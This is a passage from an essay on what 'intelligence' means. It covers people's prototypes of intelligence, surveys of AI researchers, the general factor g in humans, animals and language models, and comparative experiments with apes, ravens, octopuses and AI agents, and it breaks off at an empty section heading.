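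Typicality ratings alone do not show that a concept lacks a sharp definition. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman asked people to rate how well various numbers served as examples of an odd number. People rated 3 as a better example than 447, even though they knew the definition of "odd number" and even when they had already agreed that it makes no sense to call one number odder than another. The ratings seem to reflect how readily an example comes to mind, or how people go about recognising one, and both can vary among examples that belong equally to the category.

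Rosch and Mervis had more or less allowed for this when they wrote that their principle should hold for categories whether or not the members have common features or formal criteria. In one of their experiments, students rated pictures of cars, chairs and other objects. All the members of each category shared many attributes, and typicality still rose with family resemblance. So Neisser would predict that some people seem more typically intelligent than others, but someone who thinks intelligence has a strict definition could predict it too.

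### What laypeople list

In *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), Robert Sternberg and his colleagues looked for the prototype directly by asking people in a college library, outside a supermarket and at a railway station to list behaviours characteristic of intelligence or of its absence. Experts and another group of laypeople then gave these behaviours very similar ratings. In a third experiment, laypeople judged the intelligence of fictitious people from written descriptions, and their judgements followed the same prototype.

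The behaviours fell into three groups, and ratings within each group rose and fell together. The groups were practical problem-solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all sides of a problem; verbal ability; and social competence, which included admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are. None of the mathematical definitions gives a special place to social competence, so either those definitions leave out part of the ordinary concept or people were listing traits they admire. The second is plausible because the raters were describing an *ideally* intelligent person.

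Sternberg later repeated the exercise with professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, and also asked about creativity and wisdom. Professors within each field agreed closely, though only about a third of those who received the main questionnaire returned it. Every group except the philosophers treated intelligence and wisdom as more closely related to each other than either was to creativity. So when Goertzel says that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark, he may be describing something that many people would distinguish from a lack of intelligence.

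These studies have an important limitation when applied to machines. Neisser and Sternberg were asking what makes one person more intelligent than another, so few people would think to list abilities that nearly everyone has, such as remembering yesterday's conversation or finding the kitchen in an unfamiliar house. A machine may lack these abilities and still come close to the prototype of an intelligent person because it reasons logically and speaks fluently.

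The prototype also varies between cultures. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998) report in *Human Abilities* that Taiwanese respondents' ideas of intelligence fell into five groups, among them a general cognitive factor, intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. Another study of Chinese respondents found verbal reasoning, non-verbal reasoning and rote memory instead. The philosopher Devin Curry accepts this variety in *Street Smarts* (2021), arguing that to call people intelligent is to say they are comparatively good at solving intellectual problems the speaker thinks worth solving. If so, a Confucian scholar and a Silicon Valley engineer could disagree about who is intelligent without either making a factual mistake.

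### Experts' definitions

In 1921, the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked experts what they thought intelligence was, and 14 replied. Lewis Terman defined it as the ability to think abstractly, while Rudolf Pintner mentioned adapting to relatively new situations. Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise with 24 experts in 1986, according to EBSCO's reference article on intelligence. Sternberg and Kaufman note that learning and adaptation were prominent both times, but metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, was new in 1986. In 1996, a committee led by Neisser remarked that two dozen theorists had given two dozen somewhat different definitions.

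When Sternberg's group asked experts to rate particular behaviours, their answers were similar to one another's and to those of laypeople. People who share a prototype may well give different one-sentence definitions of it, because each picks out the features that seem most important. The experts could therefore have shared a concept of intelligence, and agreed a good deal about who is intelligent, even though their definitions varied.

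### AI researchers and the public

Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed professionals from several sectors on definitions of human and machine intelligence. They thought confusion over the word "intelligence" was misleading policymakers and investors, and they hoped to help create a unified message about the goal of AI.

A later survey asked about separate criteria instead of whole definitions. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers, most of them academics, between November 2024 and January 2025. They used other literature to help reduce the 70-odd definitions gathered by Legg and Hutter (2007) to ten criteria. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of "intelligence" and those they thought current language-model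 systems lacked.

| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Problem-solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

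The lack of unanimous agreement on any criterion does not clearly support a cluster account, because respondents judged whether each criterion was relevant, not whether it was necessary. Someone who thinks intelligence requires reasoning would give the same answer as someone who thinks reasoning merely counts in a system's favour.

Only 29% agreed that the systems of the time were intelligent. Given a list of animals and machines, the researchers called language models intelligent less often than ants and more often than amoebas. Laypeople gave a similar answer when asked about agency, meaning the ability to plan and act. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities and placed AI systems between inanimate objects and ants. Both surveys are out of date as guides to opinion about the best models, since Astra appeared more than a year and a half after Højer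 and colleagues stopped collecting answers.

About 56% of students called the systems intelligent, against 23% of senior researchers, yet the two groups chose nearly the same criteria for intelligence. They seem to mean much the same thing by the word but disagree about the machines. Perhaps they had different beliefs about what the machines could do, or different standards for how much generalisation is enough. Checkbox answers are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers whose goal was to build intelligent technology were also more likely to say that it already existed.

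A majority vote does not settle what "intelligent" ought to mean, just as a poll of sailors could not have settled how zoologists should use "fish". Most of the researchers (62%) also thought that no existing test measured intelligence adequately.

"AGI" is harder to study in this way because many people don't use the term. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), only about 70% of people at the largest AI conference seemed to know what the letters stood for, and only 10% of the public. Todd thinks the term most commonly means an AI that is more generally capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, but he bases this on prominent published definitions. Ordinary speakers may use the word more loosely. Todd says more and more people online were already calling the coding agents of early 2026 AGI.

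Surveys about when AGI will arrive usually supply a definition, so they reveal little about what people mean by the term. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an older survey posted online that year, asked experts about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. The organisers later thought they should have explained whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

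The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts in 2023 whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. The 231 who answered were almost evenly split. Answering required predicting both what machines will be able to do and how scientists will use the term, so two respondents who expected the same machines could give opposite answers if one of them doubted that scientists would ever agree on a definition.

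### Moving goalposts

People who think AI has already reached the human level often complain that sceptics keep moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the usual examples, such as chess after Deep Blue and the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 without attracting much attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that whenever a machine acquires an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people reclassify that ability as a mechanical skill so that human beings remain special.

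*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether learning about AI changes which attributes people consider essential to being human. Of the 20 human attributes they listed, ten were shared by AI, such as using logic and language, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, holding beliefs and feeling love. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each human attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Merely telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

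Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but readers of the AI article considered logic and language just as essential as the other readers did. This counts against Hofstadter's explanation, at least as an account of the immediate effect of reading one article. The experiments were also about being human rather than being intelligent, and someone can think love is essential to being human without thinking that intelligence requires it. The experiments support the idea that news about AI can change what people emphasise, but they don't show anyone raising the standard for intelligence. Santoro and Monin gathered their data before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether regular users would still react this way.

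People sometimes respond to AI by stressing how they differ from it, but not always. *AI-induced dehumanization* describes studies in which machines with social and emotional skills led participants to see other people as less human, apparently because participants judged both by the same low standard.

To show that sceptics change their criteria, researchers would have to question the same people over several years. Without such data, a change in the public argument may only mean that different people are now speaking, since those who took chess as the test in 1958 are mostly not the people who now ask for learning on the job. The nearest thing to a comparison over time in Højer and colleagues' paper is rough, because the questions and samples differed, but many researchers evidently became more willing, not less, to credit machines with understanding as the machines improved. In 2022 a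 survey of language researchers found an even split on whether text-only models could understand language in some non-trivial sense. By the winter of 2024–25, only about a third of respondents listed understanding among the things that current systems lacked.

People may have a good reason to change a standard for intelligence. If a doctor discovers that a blood test for a disease also reacts to a common medicine, she stops relying on the test, but her idea of the disease stays the same. Similarly, once Deep Blue's fast search had produced excellent chess without general ability, people could stop using chess as a test of intelligence without changing their idea of intelligence.

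This defence works only if the sceptic can say how the machine passed without the ability in question. That was easy with Deep Blue, but a model that does well in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games needs a more detailed explanation than "it's only pattern matching". Monin heard that explanation after each new advance, and it could be given for any result. The new standard must also be one that ordinary people meet. If someone has rejected several tests, each time after a machine passed, it is fair to ask him to name in advance a result that would change his mind.

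## Whether abilities go together in humans, animals and AI models

When people describe an intelligent person, they list several abilities, such as reasoning logically, speaking well and dealing sensibly with others. Surveys about the meaning of "intelligent" cannot show whether these abilities actually occur together in people, animals or machines. The question matters most to anyone who thinks intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, as Reynolds (2025) does in *From Checklists to Clusters*, because on that account the abilities should occur together and some mechanism should keep them together.

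Abilities can go together in two senses. One is that the same person has them all, as nearly every adult can remember, reason and talk. The other, which psychologists usually measure, is that people who are better than others at one task also tend to be better at another. Abilities can go together in the first sense without the second, just as everyone has both a heart and a liver, whether or not people with large hearts tend to have large livers. So a low correlation between two abilities does not show that creatures can have one without the other.

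### Correlations among mental tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in many cultures. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.5, someone above average on one test has a two-in-three chance of being above average on another.

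The general factor, g, summarises these correlations in one score per person and typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's test scores. The choice of tests has little effect on it. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), g scores from independently built test batteries correlate at more than 0.95, and g also predicts educational attainment and performance at work.

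About half of the variance is not explained by g, and some of it is structured. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges abilities in three levels, with dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, about 16 broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has absorbed from their culture), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. The theory has a middle level because tests of the same broad ability correlate more strongly with one another than g alone would predict. Fluid reasoning is closely related to g, and processing speed less so. Two people with the same g score can therefore have quite different ability profiles.

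### How much one component explains

A principal component is a weighted sum of test scores, and the first principal component uses the weights that capture as much of the variance as possible. Researchers often report the share of the variance that one component explains, a figure that is easy to misread.

Suppose ten tests are each scaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair has the same positive correlation r. The first principal component then weights all the tests equally. The plain sum of the ten scores has a variance of 10 + 90r, because each test contributes 1 and each of the 90 ordered pairs contributes r. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so we divide this by 10 to get the component's variance, 1 + 9r. The total variance of the ten tests is 10, so the component explains (1 + 9r)/10 of it, which is 37% if r is 0.3 and 82% if r is 0.8.

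With k tests, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, so it depends on the number of tests as well as the correlation.

| Correlation between tests | First component, five tests | First component, ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 82% |

Even five unrelated tests have a first component that explains 20% of the variance. Factor analysis avoids this by counting only the variance that tests share. If all the correlations equal r, a single general factor explains a share r of the variance, however many tests there are. This is why the human figure of 40 to 50% is close to the average correlation.

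### One factor, many possible causes

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and others have identified it with processing speed or a particular brain network. Krakauer calls such a cause psychological g, to distinguish it from psychometric g, the statistical summary. Several theories are consistent with psychometric g but attribute it to more than one cause.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability, simply because the tests overlap in what they draw on. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements, each stronger in some people than in others, and every test draws on a random 300 of them. Any two tests will share about 90 elements, or 30% of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.3. The first principal component of ten such tests explains 37% of the variance, even though none of the 1,000 elements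 is general.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help one another grow, a theory known as mutualism. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what more words mean. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at the limit it would reach on its own plus a fifth of the other's final level. If both limits are 10, both abilities end up at 12.5. If the first limit is 20 and the second is still 10, the first ability reaches about 22.9 and the second about 14.6. When the limits vary independently and by the same amount across people, the two abilities correlate at about 0.38.

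Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, resembles Thomson's but is more specific about what the tests share. Many kinds of test use the same few executive processes, such as directing attention and keeping intermediate results in mind, as well as processes specific to verbal or spatial problems. The executive processes can act as a bottleneck, so someone who keeps losing track of the steps will fail a spatial puzzle however good their spatial skills are. The tests are then related through many overlaps, much as Wittgenstein's games are, and g is an index of the overlap.

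All these theories predict positive correlations, so finding more of them cannot show which theory is right. Mutualism fits a homeostatic account best because it describes abilities that support one another. If Thomson is right, the correlations result largely from how many elements each test happens to use. Brain damage can also impair one ability while sparing another that goes with it in healthy people. Korsakoff's syndrome, for example, can severely impair memory but leave conversation largely intact.

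### Other animals

A general factor in animals could not be a product of schooling or written tests. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed the studies in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017) and found them consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They warned that researchers still had to establish, especially for primates, that the statistical factor really reflects general intelligence. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, and one factor explained 38% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac cite studies that found general factors in orangutans, dogs and deer.

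Poirier and colleagues were more sceptical in a later analysis, *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?* (2020). They combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they considered relatively weak support for general intelligence. At that correlation, an animal that is above average on one task has about a 56% chance of being above average on another.

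The experiment with mice and the later analysis agree more closely than they appear to. With five tasks, a component that explains 38% of the variance requires an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.23, well inside Poirier and colleagues' interval. The mice seemed to have a g almost as strong as ours mainly because the experiment used so few tasks.

The true correlation could be stronger than 0.185, because a hungry or frightened animal may do badly for reasons unrelated to its ability. If only half the variance on each task reflected stable differences between animals, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. The true correlation could also be weaker than 0.185, because a bold animal may explore every apparatus sooner than a timid one and so seem cleverer on all the tasks. The animal evidence supports at most a loose cluster of abilities, and its support is much weaker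 than that of the human evidence.

### AI models as test-takers

Researchers apply the same methods to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 language models in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance, more than it does in people. But the models did not show the four broad abilities that the researchers had taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Apart from the general factor, only a combined factor for reading and specialised knowledge appeared. All the tests used text, which may have raised the correlations, although people's scores on verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

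More recent studies found much the same. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models and found a general factor across ten benchmarks, although the models did poorly on some tasks that people find trivial.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that one number could describe each model. They gave each of 179 models a capability C, and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted these to 1,324 scores. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A model's predicted score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, their predicted scores are about 31% and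 79%.

This simple scheme works well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, and a good fit does not prove that it can. If a school tested all its pupils aged five to fifteen, one number would also predict most of their scores in reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, because the older children would do better at everything.

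Ilić and Gignac draw on an earlier proposal that "AGI" should refer to the positive correlations themselves rather than to a level of ability. Krakauer similarly concludes that AI models have general intelligence in the strictly psychometric sense. This is a legitimate technical use of the term but a poor guide to whether any particular system is AGI, because a general factor describes how the members of a population differ. Even a very strong one can appear in a population of narrow machines. If a box of pocket calculators had worn batteries, and a weaker battery caused more mistakes of every kind, their scores on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division would correlate almost perfectly. One factor would explain nearly all the variance, but none of the calculators would have general intelligence.

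### What the models share

People who take an intelligence test belong to one species and are more or less separate cases, but AI models are less independent of one another. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text, with similar methods, and then try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Each generation is also usually larger and better than the last. Any of these common influences could make scores on different tests rise and fall together.

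Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks. After he subtracted the score that each model's release date would predict, the first component still explained 77%, so general improvement over the years was only part of the cause. But models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and in how carefully they were trained.

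Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the effect of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training). Across 4,395 models, the average correlation between scores on 19 kinds of task was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. Kearns argues that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size, but his figures suggest a weaker conclusion, since 0.48 is about as high as the correlation among human tests. He also reports that one factor explained 72% of the shared variance, but that a statistical model that took account of size found two large factors instead, explaining 41% and 36%. However, that model also put the scores on a different mathematical scale, and this change alone produced almost the same split.

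The factor may also be more than a proxy for model size. If a larger network makes a model better at many tasks, size may be the cause of a general ability. Similarly, muscle mass helps people lift, push and carry, and general physical strength is still considered real.

The models are also related to one another, because many entries on the public leaderboard that Kearns used are modified or merged versions of a few base models. An analyst who counts 300 descendants of three base models as 300 separate cases will be far too confident about the result. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. After allowing for who submitted each model and how its developers trained it, they still found a strong general factor, which rose reliably with model size.

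A correlation between abilities across AI models of very different sizes does not show whether a single model uses one ability for all its tasks. In this respect, comparing models is more like comparing species than comparing people. Two abilities might be unrelated among chimpanzees but closely related across all primates, because species with larger brains do better at both. The correlation across species would not then show how one chimpanzee's mind works.

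### Where the abilities come apart

The exceptions to the general factor are fairly consistent. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a test of software engineering and worse on one that requires working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph test. They also describe an analysis of much the same data by Greg Burnham, who found a second component that combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and called it "Claudiness". The most likely explanation is that the companies had different priorities.

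Hardy and colleagues' results show similar effects of training choices. After they removed the general factor, models trained to follow instructions did much better on a test of following instructions, but tended to do worse on a test of reasoning about stories. The second effect was less consistent. Developers can evidently raise one ability without raising all the others, although people can do the same by practising a single skill, such as playing the piano.

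Krakauer thinks the general factor has begun to weaken as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among those from mid-2024, and 64% among later ones. The last figure comes from only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, so it is very weak evidence of a decline. Scores near the top of a benchmark also leave little variance to analyse.

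He also found that after he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations among his five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden, but most of it results from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and a model can be high on some benchmarks only by being low on others. Five scores that sum to zero and have equal variances have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, whether or not any abilities compete. It is more informative that competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and writing code.

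Models and people can share a factor and still solve problems differently. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test in which a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens while avoiding boxes already ruled out. People's main difficulty was remembering their earlier moves, and they scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. Only 11 people took the test, and newer models may do better, but a difference this large suggests that "working memory" refers to different things in people and in models.

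### One ability, a cluster or common training

The results from AI models support the view that abilities cluster, at least for the kinds of test researchers have used. A model's scores on a few benchmarks predict its scores on others well, with some fairly small exceptions. The results do not establish a single underlying ability, because Thomson's 1,000 elements would produce the same pattern, and so would separate skills that all improve with more parameters and data.

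Common training probably explains much of why abilities go together in AI models, but those abilities can still form a cluster. On Richard Boyd's account, the mechanisms that keep properties together can lie outside the individual, as when similar environments help to keep blackbirds alike. Developers train models on text about almost everything, test them on a wide range of tasks and work on whatever is weak. This process could keep a cluster of abilities together even if no single ability underlies them all.

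If so, the abilities will cluster only as long as developers keep working this way. A general factor calculated from ordinary language models is no use for judging a chess program, and it may also be less reliable for models trained by a new method. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, so the correlations may not hold for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators can measure how broadly a system performs without assuming that it has one underlying intelligence. They are right about measurement, because someone who wants to know whether a model can translate, write code and read X-rays can test all three. But to predict performance on an untested task, it matters why abilities go together. A single ability, or abilities that support one another, would give more reason to expect success than a history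 of training on similar benchmarks.

Experiments could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could train each copy of one model on a different skill and see which untrained skills also improved. The copies would have the same size and earlier training, so if mathematics training regularly improved planning and reading, that would be evidence that the abilities support one another or draw on something in common. A leaderboard cannot provide this evidence, because its models differ in size, data and training.

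## Experiments comparing humans, other animals and machines

Correlations among test scores show how members of one population differ, but not how a child compares with a chimpanzee or a language model. To make such comparisons, researchers have given the same tasks to different kinds of mind. The results depend heavily on which tasks they chose and how they ran them.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

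Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They wanted to know why people become so much better than other apes at so many things. If the reason is just that people have more general intelligence, children should do better on every kind of task. If people instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should be ahead mainly on social tasks, and pull ahead on other tasks only after years of language and schooling.

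Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding hidden food or judging which of two quantities is larger. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze. The table gives the proportion of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| All social tasks | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
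| Pointing to a cup to get its contents | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as well on social ones, which counts against the idea that people are uniformly better. But the tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, which had only one trial. It was one of four tasks that tested the understanding of cause and effect, and the children did better on the other three. Without it, the children lead on causality by about 0.80 to 0.63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human skill might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case.

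Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much as the apes had. This raises a doubt about the tests, because either monkeys are closer to apes than most people assume or the tasks are not sensitive enough to tell them apart.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

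In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported that a chimpanzee had beaten university students at a touch-screen task. Numerals appear in scattered places on the screen. When the player touches the 1, white squares replace the other numerals, and the player has to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hide. Three chimpanzee mothers and their young competed against nine students, according to Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*.

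In a harder version, the numerals vanished by themselves after a fraction of a second. IBTimes' *Chimps Better at Memory Game Than Humans* reports that the people did worse when this time was shortened, but the chimpanzees did not. When five numerals were shown for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right roughly 80% of the time and the students roughly 40%. Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults "tested in the same apparatus, following the same procedure".

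Ayumu and the students followed the same procedure, but he had practised for many sessions and they had not practised at all. Two people who did practise matched his accuracy, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two practised students did substantially better. Collins concludes in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that the claim of superior memory doesn't hold up. Two people are a tiny sample, but enough to show that human memory can manage the task.

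Age may also have affected the results. National Geographic's *Chimps trump university students at memory task* reports that Ayumu's mother did worse than the students. This sort of memory may fade with age in both species, so human children might have been a fairer comparison. Chimpanzees and people had similar scores over the whole series of tests, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*.

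### Ravens and octopuses

*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends Herrmann's comparison to birds. The researchers adapted the tasks for beaks instead of hands and tested eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, 12 and 16 months of age. At four months, the ravens already scored about as well as adult apes on quantities, causality and the social tasks, though not on the spatial ones. Eight birds raised by people may not be typical of ravens, but the result is evidence against the view that such skills need a brain built like a primate's.

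A useful experiment on octopuses has to account for a body very different from ours. An octopus's arms can taste, touch and move without direction from the brain. *Fighting human hubris* (Hoffmann, 2023) describes a test of whether the brain can also steer an arm. Researchers put food in one of three compartments of a transparent maze. The only route to it led out of the water, where the arm's chemical sensors were no help, so the octopus had to watch its arm through the walls and guide it by eye. Most of the animals succeeded. The test is useful for studying octopuses, but comparing their scores with a person's would be pointless, because people don't have arms that act on their own.

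Octopuses look less impressive in the usual laboratory tasks. They are slow to learn simple mazes, and in one well-known study they opened jars for food only if they had opened containers before. Yet some work out within minutes that they can put out an annoying aquarium lamp by squirting water at it. Hoffmann suspects that the standard experiments don't give octopuses a reason to try.

### What makes a comparison fair

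The octopus's lack of interest and Ayumu's practice both show that a score can reflect something other than the ability under test. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how it shows on a particular occasion. *Just aware enough* (2026) sets out the psychologist Chaz Firestone's argument that a "species-fair" comparison, including one with machines, has to allow for the limits on each participant's performance.

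Some of those limits come from the body and the setting. For safety, researchers usually test apes through bars or mesh. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* cites a review of 71 studies in which animals had to use a human cue, such as pointing, to find food. In those studies, 99% of the primates faced a barrier, compared with fewer than 1% of the dogs, and those few dogs performed worse than the others. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists studies comparing apes with children in which setting, preparation and age differed as well as species. Herrmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by seating the children behind a window too, but only the children had a parent in the room, and humans ran every test.

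Experiments also need to adjust for differences in motivation. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* reverses the usual direction of comparison by turning 12 ways wild apes use tools into games for children. Apes use tools in these ways to get food, so the researchers offered the children stickers instead. The children used tools spontaneously in 11 of the games.

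A participant may also misunderstand the task. Dogs once seemed unable to track hidden objects, because they failed when an experimenter carried a reward in a container to a hiding place and left the reward there. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz explain in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that the dogs were following the container instead of the reward, and that they pass other tests of the same ability. Language models had similar trouble with long sums, partly because they read text in chunks that split large numbers in awkward places. Splitting the digits from right to left greatly improved their arithmetic.

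A subject can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The horse Clever Hans appeared to do sums by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to cues his owner gave unconsciously. A comparison therefore needs to control for other ways of passing, as well as for failures unrelated to the ability.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of measuring animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of what people can do. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples. Children do not reliably bend a wire into a hook without help until they are eight to ten, though the task seems trivial. And some adults avoid a trap placed on top of a tube, even though nothing can fall into it there. A crow that did the same might seem to lack any understanding of gravity.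 Researchers can avoid this bias by testing people on a task before deciding what failure means.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the related mistake of dismissing an ability because a machine does not exercise it in a recognisably human way. Avoiding both biases does not require being lenient with machines. If a model fails a task because it cannot see the screen, the failure is not evidence about its reasoning, but it is good evidence that the model cannot yet do jobs that involve looking at screens.

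### Animal experiments for artificial agents

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena in which researchers can rebuild experiments from animal psychology. The player, human or artificial, steers a ball towards green and yellow "food" and away from red hazards, around walls, over ramps and through tunnels. In a 2019 competition, developers submitted agents knowing which objects might appear but not what the tests would be.

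Voudouris and Crosby's team then gave 40 of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 of the agents. The children watched a two-minute video and played some practice rounds, and they had twice as long for each task to allow for their reaction times. They earned an average of 61% of the available points, against 34% for the agents and 49% for the best agent. The two groups did about equally well at reaching visible food and choosing the better of two rewards, but the children did much better at taking detours and remembering food that had rolled behind something.

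The agents also did much worse at a simple task when the walls and floor were an unusual colour, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts that depended on how the arena looked. Both groups did badly at using tools. At least six children solved every task, though, so every task was within a child's ability.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested three language models on the same 40 tasks. The children did clearly better, and the models managed little beyond the easiest levels. But the models had a clumsy way of seeing and moving. Each received only one picture after each batch of commands, so a model that turned in a full circle could pass the food without seeing it. Each also had at most 30 turns to give commands. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the models did badly because of poor physical understanding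 or poor controls. Models from mid-2024 are also weak evidence about those of late 2026.

More recent models have taken tests designed for rodents. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine classic experiments, including mazes and lever-pressing, into maps made of text characters. The models had to discover the goal from rewards alone. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7% of trials, compared with a reference figure of 78.9% for rodents and 38% for an agent that moved at random. In an eight-armed maze that requires remembering which arms have already been visited, Opus 4.7 always succeeded, while the rodent figure was 70%.

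These results do not show that the model is cleverer than a rat. Bugaud tested no animals and estimated the rodent figures from published experiments with different procedures. The model was also scored on whichever of three views of each maze suited it best. The most serious problem is in the water maze, where a rat has to learn the position of a platform hidden under the surface. The text map marks the platform with a symbol, so a simple program that reads the map can go straight to it. Bugaud attributes the results to the model and its interface together, since one smaller model scored anywhere from 20% to 57% depending on the settings.

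### People and the newest models

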